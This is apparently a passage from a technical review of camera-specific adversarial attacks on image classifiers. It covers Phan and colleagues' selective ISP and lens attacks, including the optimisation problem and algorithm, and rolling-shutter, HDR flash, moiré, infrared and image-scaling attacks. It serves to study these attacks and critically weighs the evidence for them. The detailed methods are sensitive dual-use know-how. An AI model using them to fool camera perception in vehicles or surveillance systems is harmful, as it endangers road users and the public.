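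Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested neural networks as stand-ins for unknown functions more generally. They compared two ways of adding such a network to an optimisation method that solved 67 of 117 test problems to high accuracy on its own. The number fell to 65 when the network's gradient replaced the method's own estimate, but rose to 84 when the network only proposed steps and the method accepted them after checking the true function. They also found that the networks were reliable only within a limited distance of their training data.

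The local proxy stays within that limit because its training perturbations cover the same range as the attack's. But Phan and colleagues' attack relies on the proxy's gradient for all 30 rounds without checking the real ISP between rounds, which is the riskier of the two uses. Bian and Xie's problems mostly had 16 variables or fewer and provided no gradient, so their figures may not apply to images.

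### What direct queries would cost

An attacker could also estimate gradients from the real device by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect. At Phan and colleagues' 3 seconds per query, doing this separately for each of the 2,304,000 values in one of their RAW images would take 80 days for a single gradient. Existing query-based attacks need far fewer queries because they estimate the gradient from a sample of directions, but according to Phan and colleagues they still need a few thousand per image. At 3,000 queries, an image would take two and a half hours, or more than four hours when the lens is part of the attack and each query takes 5 seconds.

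The 1,000 test images would have taken over three months. By comparison, collecting the ISP's output for the proxy's 4,700 training and validation images takes about four hours, and each round of perturbed test images takes another 50 minutes.

Phan and colleagues considered using their knowledge of the classifier to reduce the number of queries, since only the ISP's Jacobian is unknown. They concluded that this would take at least as many queries, because the Jacobian has so many columns. That overestimates the number needed for an ISP that only mixes neighbouring pixels, because a single query can test many widely spaced pixels at once. For simple demosaicing followed by a 13-by-13 filter, 225 queries would be enough for one gradient. Thirty rounds would still take more than five hours per image, and this method fails for any stage that depends on the whole picture, such as automatic white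 balance.

The 3 seconds come more from the test set-up than from the hardware. Phan and colleagues say the Mali-C71 can process 12-megapixel images at up to 100 per second. A manufacturer that could feed RAW images to the chip at that speed would complete 3,000 queries in half a minute and might not need a proxy.

Momeni and colleagues describe a compromise in which the real system computes each output and the proxy supplies only the derivatives. For an attack on one ISP, this would take one query per round, or 90 seconds per image with Phan and colleagues' equipment. The classifier's gradient would always be computed on the real ISP's output.

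### Newer models of ISPs

Photography researchers imitate ISPs for other purposes, such as removing blur or making one camera's pictures look like another's. Starting from their models could work better for an attacker than training a network from scratch.

*ParamISP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) models an ISP using the sensor sensitivity, exposure time, aperture and focal length that cameras record in their JPEG files. Without these settings, a network learns an average of the ISP's behaviour. Including them reduced the typical error by about 15% when reconstructing RAW images from a Nikon D7000's finished pictures. For an attacker, such a model could stay accurate when the light changes. The Camera-Agnostic Patch attack also uses a proxy with adjustable settings. Training *ParamISP* on five cameras together, and then on the target camera alone, substantially improved the results.

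*Uni-ISP* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to cover five phones. The phones share most of the network, and each has its own embedding, a short list of numbers that adapts the network to that phone. To add a new phone, Li and colleagues only had to train a new embedding on pictures of ten scenes. A camera-specific attack needs gradients for every camera involved, so using one network for several cameras would save work.

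Both papers measure accuracy in decibels of signal-to-noise ratio. The table converts their results for RAW-to-finished-picture models into typical errors on the 0–255 scale:

| Model | Cameras | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Sony A7R3 | 45.5 dB | 1.4 levels |
| Kim and colleagues | Nikon D7000 | 34.1 dB | 5 levels |
| Kim and colleagues | Samsung Galaxy S7 | 29.0 dB | 9 levels |
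| Li and colleagues | Five phones, full training | 29.2 dB | 9 levels |
| Li and colleagues | Four new phones, ten scenes each | 20.5–23.4 dB | 17–24 levels |

The usual bound for perturbations of finished images is eight levels, so for most phones the model's error is larger than the perturbation. Errors that stay the same when the attacker changes the input don't affect the gradient, but these figures don't separate them from errors that change with the input. Proxies trained on ten scenes are probably too crude for camera-specific attacks without further training.

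InvISP, an invertible network from 2021, converts finished pictures to RAW data and back, and Zhao and colleagues use it in both directions in an attack. An attacker who has only a finished picture could use such a model to estimate the RAW image behind it. The estimate is never exact because, as *RAW-Flow* (2026) points out, the finished picture has already lost information through rounding. Kim and colleagues found that InvISP reproduces pictures almost perfectly on a round trip but does much worse if someone alters the RAW image in between, as an attacker would.

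Most of these models need pairs of RAW and finished images, and *Experts-Guided Unbalanced Optimal Transport for ISP Learning from Unpaired and/or Paired Data* (2025) notes that researchers have to collect new pairs for every new sensor. Two recent methods avoid this. *Learned Lightweight Smartphone ISP with Unpaired Data* (2025) trains a network to match the colours and textures of a target collection, and *Lightweight Unpaired Smartphone ISP Transfer with Semantic Pseudo-Pairing* (2026) matches each RAW image with finished pictures of similar content. Both learn the general look of a set of pictures, but an attack depends on how one particular ISP responds to small changes in individual pixels, so these methods are poor substitutes for real pairs.

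Photographs from a camera that saves both RAW and JPEG files provide real pairs for training an ordinary proxy. A local proxy also requires the ISP's output for RAW images that the attacker has altered, but a phone normally processes only what its own sensor has just recorded. An attacker can instead put the perturbation in front of the lens. For their attacks on lenses, Phan and colleagues trained a proxy for the entire camera that takes the image on a monitor as input and outputs the finished picture. This requires no access to the camera's internal data, but every training pair requires a new photograph.

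## Attacking one image signal processor while sparing the others

An attacker with a local proxy for each ISP can use the gradients of several cameras at once to search for a perturbation that works on only one of them. Phan and colleagues presented this kind of search at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2021 and tested it on two hardware and two software ISPs. Their perturbations made the classifier output the target class for more than 92% of images processed by the intended ISP, while it mislabelled fewer than 5% of those processed by any one of the other ISPs.

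### The constrained problem

Let f be the system that the attacker wants to fool, made up of an ISP and the classifier, and let f₁ to f_T be systems with the same classifier behind T other ISPs. Before the attack, all of them label the RAW image x correctly. The ideal perturbation δ solves this problem:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t), with no value of δ larger than ε
subject to f_j(x + δ) = f_j(x) for every j from 1 to T

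The first line describes an ordinary attack with target class t. The second requires every probability behind the other ISPs to stay exactly as it was, including those of labels that nobody would notice. RAW images have far more values than there are conditions to meet, so the linear picture suggests plenty of room. Phan and colleagues warn, however, that the perturbations that meet all the conditions may be ones that leave the loss high and fool nobody. They therefore replace the conditions with penalties:

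minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ λ_j · L(f_j(x + δ), f_j(x))

Each penalty is a cross-entropy loss, −Σ p_k · log(q_k), where p_k is the probability of label k before the attack and q_k is the probability after it. The penalty is lowest when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged. Apart from a constant, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights λ_j are all 1.

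*Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) had already used a sum of this kind to fool some handwritten-digit classifiers and spare others. With four classifiers there are 15 ways to choose which ones to fool, and the attack succeeded for every choice on all 25 test images. Those classifiers had different weights but received the same picture, whereas in Phan and colleagues' problem classifiers with the same weights receive different pictures.

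### The algorithm

With equal weights, the attack term dominates the sum at first. If the classifier gives "plane" a probability of 0.001 behind the intended ISP, raising it to 0.9 lowers the attack term by 6.8. Behind another ISP, suppose "black swan" starts at 0.9 and a single other label has the remaining 0.1. Lowering "black swan" to 0.75 raises the penalty by only 0.07, and lowering it to 0.4, which changes the label, raises the penalty by 0.55. A perturbation that fools both cameras therefore scores nearly as well as one that fools only the intended camera.

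Phan and colleagues found that separate steps for the two terms gave better results:

1. Start from a random δ within the bound.
2. Clip the perturbed RAW image to its valid range.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack term through the intended ISP's local proxy, and move every value by α in the direction that lowers the term.
4. Compute the gradient of the summed penalties through the other ISPs' local proxies, and move every value by α in the direction that lowers the sum.
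5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 use only the signs of their gradients, so step 4 is as large as step 3 even when the penalties are tiny. Roughly, a value moves by 2α in a round if the two gradients agree on the direction, and stays where it is if they disagree. Multiplying all the weights λ_j by the same factor no longer has any effect.

It is unclear how much the separate steps helped. The preprint that Phan and colleagues released in February 2021 describes only the combined sum, but its result tables are identical to those in the June version, so either procedure could have produced the published figures. The printed algorithm also omits the projection that keeps δ within ε. Without it, two steps of 50 in each of 30 rounds could move a value by 3,000, past the bound of 2,000. The code probably includes the projection, since the problem statement includes the bound.

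### The experiment

For the test set, Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set on a monitor and photographed each one with a tripod-mounted camera that had a Sony IMX249 sensor. They processed each RAW image with all four ISPs, reduced the results to 224 by 224 pixels and passed them to the classifier.

The hardware ISPs were the Mali-C71 and the Myriad 2. The two software ISPs were simpler. The Demosaicing ISP only applies white balance and fills in the missing colours, and the Bilateral Filter ISP adds a noise-removing filter to those steps. Neither maps tones or corrects colours, so their output probably differs from a hardware ISP's more than pictures from two commercial cameras differ from each other.

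The classifier was ResNet-101, which labels 76.4% of ImageNet images correctly. Phan and colleagues trained it further on images from the ISPs, because unfamiliar colours could otherwise cause errors unrelated to the attack. Their method assumes that the classifier is more than 70% accurate on images from each ISP.

Every image received a random target class and a perturbation of at most 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, or 125 of the sensor's 4,096 levels. Phan and colleagues call this imperceptible in the preprint and on the project page, but in the final paper they say only that the bound gives reliable success rates. They report no test with human viewers in any version, and a change of this size could be visible in dark areas, where tone mapping amplifies it.

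### Results with and without sparing

Each cell of the table shows the result of the single-camera attack, followed by that of the camera-specific attack. The success rate counts only images classified as the target class, while the transfer rate counts images given any wrong label.

| Intended ISP | Success rate | Transfer to Myriad 2 | Transfer to Mali-C71 | Transfer to Bilateral Filter ISP | Transfer to Demosaicing ISP |
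|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% → 92.2% | – | 28.4% → 4.3% | 31.3% → 0.0% | 39.7% → 0.0% |
| Mali-C71 | 94.4% → 93.8% | 34.3% → 4.8% | – | 14.5% → 0.0% | 18.7% → 0.0% |
| Bilateral Filter ISP | 97.3% → 97.3% | 29.8% → 4.7% | 18.9% → 4.5% | – | 94.3% → 0.0% |
| Demosaicing ISP | 98.2% → 98.2% | 25.2% → 4.8% | 23.3% → 4.2% | 40.4% → 0.0% | – |

Most single-camera attacks failed on the other ISPs, even when they weren't designed to spare them. Transfer rates ranged from 14.5% to 40.4% and averaged 28%, excluding the 94.3% rate between the two software ISPs. Changing the ISP therefore stops most attacks of this strength, but it isn't a dependable defence, since more than a quarter still caused an error.

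Sparing the other ISPs barely lowered the success rate, which fell by 1.3 percentage points for the Myriad 2, 0.6 for the Mali-C71, and not at all for the software ISPs. With 1,000 images, a rate of about 93% has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points, so even the larger drop could be chance. The generous bound probably made the drops smaller, because a single-camera attack with strength to spare can give some up and still reach the target class. Phan and colleagues report camera-specific results for only one bound, so nobody knows how quickly success would fall with a smaller one.

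The remaining transfer depends almost entirely on which ISP the attacker tries to spare. It is 4.2% to 4.8% for the hardware ISPs and 0.0% for the software ISPs, whichever ISP the attack is meant to fool. Errors in the proxies are the likely cause. An attacker can differentiate the software ISPs exactly but has to estimate the hardware ISPs' gradients. (Zero errors in 1,000 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.)

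In one set of examples, Phan and colleagues applied three different perturbations to the same photograph of a Japanese spaniel, targeting the Myriad 2, the Mali-C71 and the Bilateral Filter ISP in turn. Each perturbation made the classifier label the targeted ISP's image "missile" with 95% to 99% confidence, while it still labeled the other three ISPs' images "Japanese spaniel". The attacker can therefore choose which ISP to target with a given photograph.

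### The strict success rate

The strict success rate measures how often the attack succeeds on the intended ISP and spares all the others on the same image, which the success rate and three transfer rates don't show. It counts an image only if the intended ISP yields the target class and the classifier behind every other ISP keeps its label, with a confidence within 0.15 of the original. For example, a fall in confidence from 92% to 78% would pass, but a fall from 94% to 78% would not.

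Phan and colleagues give these strict rates in their supplement. The middle columns show how often the classifier's confidence changed by more than 0.15 on images from a spared hardware ISP. It never changed that much on images from the software ISPs.

| Intended ISP | Success rate | Confidence changed behind Myriad 2 | Confidence changed behind Mali-C71 | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
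| Myriad 2 | 92.2% | – | 5.4% | 87.6% |
| Mali-C71 | 93.8% | 7.1% | – | 88.9% |
| Bilateral Filter ISP | 97.3% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 91.4% |
| Demosaicing ISP | 98.2% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 92.1% |

The strict rates are 4.6 to 6.1 points below the ordinary ones because some perturbations fool the intended system but also disturb a hardware ISP they should have spared. The same images tend to fail for both hardware ISPs. In the attacks on the Bilateral Filter ISP, only 8.6% of images failed the strict test for any reason, yet 6.9% showed a large change behind the Myriad 2 and 5.6% behind the Mali-C71, so at least 3.9% must have changed behind both. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 0.4%. Some photographs are evidently harder to attack selectively than others, perhaps because the classifier was already less sure of them.

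This clustering helps an attacker who wants to spare many cameras, because the failures add up more slowly than you would expect from the individual rates. Two hardware ISPs are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

The paper's conclusion claims a strict success rate of more than 90% for the ISP attacks, but the four rates average exactly 90.0%, and the rates for both hardware ISPs are below 90%. The 92% in the abstract appears to be the ordinary success rate for the Myriad 2, which does not account for what happens behind the other ISPs.

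### Two ISPs that share almost everything

Attacks on the Bilateral Filter ISP also worked behind the Demosaicing ISP 94.3% of the time, the highest transfer rate in the first table, because patterns that survive the filter work without it too. The camera-specific attack caused no errors behind the Demosaicing ISP, and its success rate against the Bilateral Filter ISP stayed at 97.3%.

The earlier two-pixel example suggests how an attack can affect one ISP and spare another. ISP A passes both pixels through, ISP B averages them, and the classifier's weights are (3, 1). The perturbation (−1, 3) is the sum of an equal change to both pixels, (1, 1), and a difference between them, (−2, 2). Behind A, the equal change raises the score by 4 and the difference lowers it by 4, so the score stays the same. Behind B, averaging removes the difference, and the remaining equal change raises the score by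 4.

To fool only the system with the filter, an attacker can combine a coarse pattern that misleads the classifier with a fine pattern that cancels its effect. The filter removes the fine pattern, so the coarse one misleads the classifier. To fool only the system without the filter, the attacker can use fine patterns alone, because the filter removes them from the other system's image. Phan and colleagues don't analyse the perturbations this way, but their results are consistent with this explanation.

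The result confirms that a high transfer rate doesn't rule out camera-specific attacks. Still, this is the easiest test of two similar ISPs, because both are short programs with exact gradients. Two tunings of the same commercial chip would be a harder and more realistic test, because the attacker would need proxies accurate enough to capture the difference between the tunings. The experiment doesn't cover that case, since its only two hardware ISPs have quite different designs.

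### What the attacker had to control

Phan and colleagues call the experiment a "physical ISP attack", and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) includes it among physical attacks. The experiment used physical ISPs, but the researchers added the perturbation to the RAW data after capture, not to an object in the scene.

That choice limits the practical importance of sparing other ISPs. If someone alters the data between one camera's sensor and its ISP, the altered data never reaches any other camera, so the attack doesn't need to be selective. Selectivity matters when the same RAW image goes through several ISPs, for instance when people open a shared file in different programs, or when several cameras photograph a scene that contains the perturbation. The ISP experiment establishes that differences in processing alone can make an attack selective,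 but not that an attacker could exploit them from outside the camera.

The stored RAW images also made the task easier. Phan and colleagues computed each perturbation for one image and tested it on that same image, with the same noise. A live camera records new noise in every frame, and a moving one also records a new scene. At 30 frames per second, an attacker who recomputed the perturbation for every frame would have about 33 milliseconds for 30 rounds of gradients through four proxies. A single perturbation that worked for many images would avoid the recomputation, but the experiment did not include one.

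The attacker also needed the classifier's weights and access to every ISP, including the ones the attack was meant to spare. Each additional hardware ISP would require several more hours of queries with the test equipment.

The attack does nothing to spare a camera that is left out of the computation. Phan and colleagues measured transfer only to ISPs that the attacker had included. For an ISP left out, the single-camera rates of 14.5% to 40.4% are probably the best available guess, though an ISP closely related to the target could be fooled much more often.

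*Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* offers some evidence that designing an attack to spare one system does not protect others. After an ordinary attack on one digit classifier, a classifier not used to compute the attack still had an average confidence of 0.843 in the right label. After an attack that fooled one classifier and deliberately spared another, this fell to 0.778. The comparison used small networks and 25 images of the digit zero, so it can't predict a rate for cameras, but it gives no reason to expect an attack that spares three known ISPs to spare a fourth.

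### One sensor and one classifier

All the RAW images came from one sensor and lens. This strengthens the test of the ISP, because nothing else could have caused the different labels. Real cameras also differ in their sensors, lenses and positions, which gives an attacker more to exploit but also more to model. The monitor limited the test conditions further. Its brightness range is much smaller than that of a road at night, so the Mali-C71's stages for extreme contrast probably had little effect, and the light did not change between the shots used to train the proxies and those under attack.

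The camera-specific results also come from a single classifier, ResNet-101. Its extra training included pictures from the ISPs, which may have made it more stable behind the ones the attack was meant to spare. A classifier trained on only one camera's pictures might make more mistakes behind the others, making it harder for an attack to spare them, but it might equally be easier to fool.

Phan and colleagues tested one other network, a 152-layer classifier that Xie and colleagues had designed and trained to resist attacks. Up to 58.2% of attacks succeeded when the perturbations were shown on the monitor, compared with the 26.6% that Xie and colleagues had reported for perturbations added directly to the classifier's input. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the perturbation on the monitor stayed within 16/255 but the camera amplified it beyond that limit before it reached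 the classifier. The test included no cameras that the attack was meant to spare, so it does not show whether a classifier of this kind would be harder to attack selectively.

### Follow-up since 2021

No one appears to have published a replication of the ISP results or tested a camera-specific ISP attack on newer models, such as vision transformers or models that combine images and language. The figures therefore describe a 2021 attack on a classifier of that time. The geometry of the effect is not specific to ResNet-101, because any classifier with a gradient will have different sensitive directions behind different ISPs, but it is not known how large a perturbation a newer model would require.

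Few researchers have worked on the subject. In 2024, Kühr and colleagues counted four papers on attacks in the ISP's part of the pipeline: the one on this attack and three that exploit the way software shrinks images. Zhang and colleagues, who include Heide, cite the attack as an exception to the usual assumption that cameras leave such patterns unaltered. In July 2026, it was the only example of a camera-specific attack that Zhao and colleagues named. They describe hardware pipelines as selectively amplifying the harmful pattern, but this is at most part of the explanation, because the perturbation remained visible in the output of all four ISPs.

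*Adversarial RAW* (2022) is the closest extension. It computes perturbations of RAW images for the same two kinds of software ISP and for OpenISP, a longer software pipeline that it treats as having no usable gradient. For OpenISP, it trains an ordinary proxy on RAW photographs and their finished versions, without the extra training on perturbed images that Phan and colleagues needed. All the attacks on OpenISP still produced the intended label for each of five target images.

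An ordinary proxy was probably enough because this attack has a different aim. It hides a second picture in the RAW data, which appears when software shrinks the finished image, and the classifier then correctly labels the hidden picture. The proxy only has to predict roughly what the finished pixels will look like, not reproduce the ISP's response to a delicate pattern. *Adversarial RAW* supports the general idea of attacking RAW images through a proxy, but it does not try to spare other ISPs, so it does not test the camera-specific result.

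## Attacks that depend on the lens, the sensor or image scaling

In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues displayed the perturbation on a monitor instead of adding it to RAW data, so any camera could photograph it. They tested whether it could fool a classifier when photographed through one lens but not fool the same classifier through another. Other researchers have built attacks that depend on the sensor or on the software that shrinks images for a model, both of which also differ between devices.

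### Two lenses in front of one ISP

Phan and colleagues used the Mali-C71 in all these tests and changed only the lens. One lens was the Fujinon CF12.5HA-1, a commercial glass lens with a 54-degree field of view. The other was a Cooke triplet, a classic three-element design, with a 25-degree field of view. They optimised it for their sensor and made it in acrylic. They trained a separate whole-camera proxy for each lens.

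The perturbation could change each displayed value by up to 0.08 of the brightness range, or about 20 levels out of 255. This is more than twice the usual bound for image files. Phan and colleagues chose this larger bound because the pattern weakens between the screen and the picture.

| Intended lens | Success rate, single-camera attack | Transfer rate to the other lens | Strict success rate, camera-specific attack |
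|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinon | 96.7% | 41.4% | 82.6% |
| Cooke triplet | 95.9% | 34.3% | 83.9% |

Changing the lens therefore stopped most single-camera attacks, much as changing the ISP did. The camera-specific attack, which also penalises changes behind the other lens, had a success rate of about 90% on the targeted lens and a transfer rate below 10%. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a black stork "bolete", a kind of mushroom, behind whichever lens the attack targeted, and "black stork" behind the other.

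About one attack in six failed the strict test, so the paper's claim of more than 90% strict success is wrong for lenses too. The strict rates are lower than the 87.6% to 92.1% for ISPs, even though the attacker had to leave only one other camera unaffected, instead of three. A likely reason is that a lens proxy has to imitate the lens, sensor and ISP together, and every new photograph of the screen contains new noise, whereas the ISP experiment reused stored RAW images.

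### Fine patterns that one lens blurs

Every lens spreads each point of light over a small area, which weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. The optical transfer function describes how much of a wave pattern's contrast survives at each spatial frequency (the number of waves per millimetre).

Suppose lens A keeps 90% of the contrast of a coarse pattern and 60% of a fine one, while lens B keeps 90% and 10%. Suppose also that both patterns push the classifier equally strongly towards the wrong label. An attacker who wants to fool only the system with lens B can combine a coarse pattern of strength 1 with a fine pattern of strength −1.5:

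- Behind lens A, the effect is 0.9 − 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.
- Behind lens B, it is 0.9 − 1.5 · 0.1 = 0.75.

Lens B has the same effect here as the noise-removing filter in the comparison of the two software ISPs.

Phan and colleagues found distinctive wave patterns for each lens in their perturbations, and they conclude that the attack exploits frequency bands specific to each lens's transfer function. The images fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the transfer function's effect. The Cooke triplet has twice the Fujinon's focal length, so from the same position it also magnifies the screen twice as much, and the attack may partly depend on that difference.

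### The same bound with and without the camera

The Cooke triplet is also the lens Phan and colleagues used when they raised the success rate from 0.1% to as much as 95% by modelling the camera. In one example, the goal was to have a picture of a hussar monkey classified as "shoji", a Japanese paper screen. The attack that ignored the camera left the label unchanged at 88% confidence, while the one that modelled it produced "shoji" at 99%.

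Although the two perturbations had the same bound, Phan and colleagues note that the successful one was more structured and easier to see. It probably had to be coarser to survive the lens, and people notice coarse patterns more easily than fine ones. The comparison shows that at this bound an attacker needs to model the camera, but it doesn't show that the resulting attack is inconspicuous.

An attacker who can touch the camera can also change the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch on a lens or its protective cover that turns small, bright lights into streaks, which distort a model's estimates of distance. Experiments with pairs of clean and scratched camera views confirmed the effect in real pictures. The attack is specific to the scratched camera, since an identical camera with a clean lens records no streaks.

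### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Most phones, webcams and surveillance cameras have CMOS sensors, which usually expose and read their rows of pixels one after another, a method called a rolling shutter. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, some rows collect light while it is bright and others while it is dim, so the picture contains stripes. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so it records no stripes.

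Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this effect to make a classifier output a chosen label. They describe the brightness of pixel x in row y as

I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) · g(y)

I_amb is the picture under ordinary room light, and I_sig is the picture under the attacker's lamp alone at full strength. The factor g(y) is the lamp's average brightness, between 0 and 1, during the exposure of row y. The camera properties that determine g are how long each row collects light and how much later each row starts than the row above.

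Sayles and colleagues tested the attack with a Samsung Galaxy S7, which reads a row in about 10 microseconds. At an exposure of 1/750 of a second, each row collects light for as long as the phone takes to read 133 rows. At 1/250 of a second, it collects light for as long as the phone takes to read 400 rows, which averages out most of the lamp's changes. About 94% of attacks succeeded at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, but none did at exposures longer than 1/250. When the researchers photographed a coffee mug from many angles, the classifier labelled it "perfume" in 84% of the photographs taken at 1/2000 of a second and 72% of those taken at 1/750.

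Stripes offer much less control than changes to individual pixels, so they could not produce some labels. Sayles and colleagues first searched for labels that stripes could produce from a given object. Even for the three best labels per object, success rates in simulation ranged from 35% to 99%.

The attack was computed for one phone's timing and tested only on that phone. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) pointed a flickering laser at eight cameras. The laser produced stripes in the images from all seven cameras with rolling shutters, including a Google Nest and an iPhone 7, but failed on the eighth, which had a global shutter.

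The stripes vary between cameras, even under the same light. The number of rows that a flash brightens is roughly

(exposure time + duration of the flash) / time between rows

The time between rows was 46.3 microseconds for a Logitech webcam and 18.5 for an Axis surveillance camera, so with equal exposures the same flash covers about 2.5 times as many rows on the Axis. The Axis also reads about 1,080 rows that never appear in its video, so roughly half the stripes fall outside the picture.

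Exposure is harder to predict because the camera adjusts it to the light. In the worst case, a wrong estimate made the stripes more than four times as large as intended, though in about 70% of cases their size was within a factor of two. The frame rate also matters because, as *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, the stripes drift through successive frames if the light's flicker doesn't match the camera's timing.

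Köhler and colleagues had no feedback from the target camera, so they couldn't choose where the stripes fell or which error the stripes caused. They overlaid recorded stripes on driving and surveillance videos and counted how many objects each of two detectors missed. The stripes hid up to 90% of objects from one detector and up to 65% from the other. Neither group tried to fool one rolling-shutter camera and spare another, but a camera with a global shutter or a long exposure is largely immune to the stripes anyway.

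### Flashes during multi-exposure capture

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This works only if the light stays roughly constant between exposures. To break that assumption, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, pointed the same pulsed light at seven cameras in a dark room. The table shows how brightness changed relative to a steady light, and how many frames lost at least 80% of their brightness relative to a steady light and to random flashing.

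| Camera | Median change in brightness (vs steady light) | Very dark frames (vs steady light) | Very dark frames (vs random flashing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
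| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | −41.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The same light made pictures from some cameras much brighter and pictures from others darker. The iPhone's frames alternated between brighter and darker, and the onn camera lost contrast mainly in parts of the picture. In all ten trials, the Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would in a dark scene. It never did so under steady light or random flashing.

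HDR is probably not the only cause, because 27% of the frames from the comparison camera, which had HDR turned off, still lost at least half their brightness relative to steady light. Simulations suggest that the attack depends on darkness, since daylight reduced its effect to less than about 8% even at close range. Domeke and colleagues measured picture quality rather than a classifier's errors, so their results show that cameras respond differently to an attack, but not that an attacker can choose the label a classifier gives to one camera's images.

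### Moiré patterns

When two fine, regular patterns with slightly different spacing overlap, they produce a much larger pattern of bands, called moiré. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) gives overlapping fences and photographs of screens as everyday examples. In a photograph of a screen, one pattern is the screen's grid of coloured dots and the other is the camera's grid of pixels and colour filters.

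A small difference between cameras can change the bands considerably. If the screen's pattern repeats every 10 units and the sensor's every 11, the bands repeat every 110 units, because 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110. If the sensor's pattern repeats every 10.5 units instead, the bands repeat every 210. *UniDemoiré* (2025), a paper on removing moiré from photographs, lists the sensor's pixel density, the lens's focal length and the screen's layout among the main influences. The bands also depend on the camera's position.

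*Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) photographed screens with a Google Pixel 4, a Sony camera and a Huawei phone. The moiré patterns varied with the camera and its position, and only some of them made a classifier err. The researchers then simulated the effect to compute perturbations for image files, so the attack did not have to work through a particular camera.

*Through the Lens* (2025) measured the effect of real moiré on detectors of deepfakes (faked videos of people). One detector scored 68% on the original material, 58% when an iPhone had filmed it from a screen and 55% when a Samsung phone had. Most of the loss came from filming a screen, whichever phone was used, and the three-point gap between the phones could have other causes, such as their ISPs. Simulated moiré was a poor substitute for real moiré, since it lowered one detector's performance by 21.4 percentage points but improved that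 of two others in one version of the test.

These experiments provide little evidence about cars, whose cameras often have different colour filters. Kühr and colleagues rated one moiré attack a high risk in their 2024 survey because it needs only standard equipment and no inside knowledge. But they found no attack or defence that dealt with the colour filter array itself.

### Infrared light

Silicon sensors respond to near-infrared light (about 780 to 1,000 nanometres), which people can't see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it. An infrared pattern can therefore be invisible to people and absent from a filtered camera's images, but bright in an unfiltered camera's images.

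Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, using one type of Sony sensor with and without the filter. They placed a rotating infrared display in front of a traffic sign. Two classifiers mislabelled every image taken without the filter, but labelled every image taken with it correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. This is the clearest hardware comparison of any attack in this section, because only the filter changed. The attack also needed no computation to leave the filtered camera unaffected.

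On unfiltered cameras, the same infrared light appears red, purple or magenta depending on the sensor's sensitivity, so an attacker has more control over the pattern's shape than its colour. The camera captures the whole rotating pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one turn, which restricts the attack to dusk, night and other dim conditions.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that car makers have reasons to leave out an infrared filter: it adds cost, worsens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. They projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and reached success rates of up to 100%, including in attacks with a chosen target class. They wanted the patterns to work with any camera, but assumed throughout that the camera had no infrared filter. An attack can therefore work across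 cameras without the filter and still have no effect on cameras that have one.

The same camera can move from one group to the other. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) describes surveillance cameras that filter out infrared light by day and rely on it at night. Its attack uses patterns on clothing to hide people from the detector, and it works only in infrared mode.

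### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Software or the ISP usually shrinks a photograph before a vision model receives it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that image-scaling attacks work because many scaling algorithms don't give every pixel the same weight. An attacker who alters only the most heavily weighted pixels can control the small picture while hardly changing the large one. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph that looks like a sheep to a person but becomes a wolf when software shrinks it for the model.

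Scaling software might have to reduce a block of 4 by 4 pixels to a single pixel when 15 of them have a light value of 200 and one has a dark value of 20. An algorithm that keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest may pick the dark one and output 20. An algorithm that averages all 16 pixels outputs (15 · 200 + 20) / 16, or about 189, which is close to the value of the light pixels. If this happens in every block, the first algorithm can produce an entirely different picture, while the second produces a slightly darker version of the one that people see.

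Such an attack depends on the scaling software rather than the model, because the small picture really does show a wolf and any good classifier will label it "wolf". *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared common software libraries and found that they differ in their approach to anti-aliasing, the smoothing that prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns. Pillow averages over a wider area when it shrinks a picture, as do PyTorch and JAX if anti-aliasing is switched on. scikit-image blurs the picture first. Two apps that use the same model can therefore give it different pictures from the same file.

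*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that only some platforms were vulnerable with their default settings. Anti-aliasing completely stopped the attacks studied in the paper and reduced performance by only a couple of percent. However, anti-aliasing can't preserve all the information in an image, because the smaller version has fewer values. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructed pairs of visibly different images that become identical when shrunk from 896 to 448 pixels with bicubic scaling, a common method that takes a weighted average of nearby pixels.

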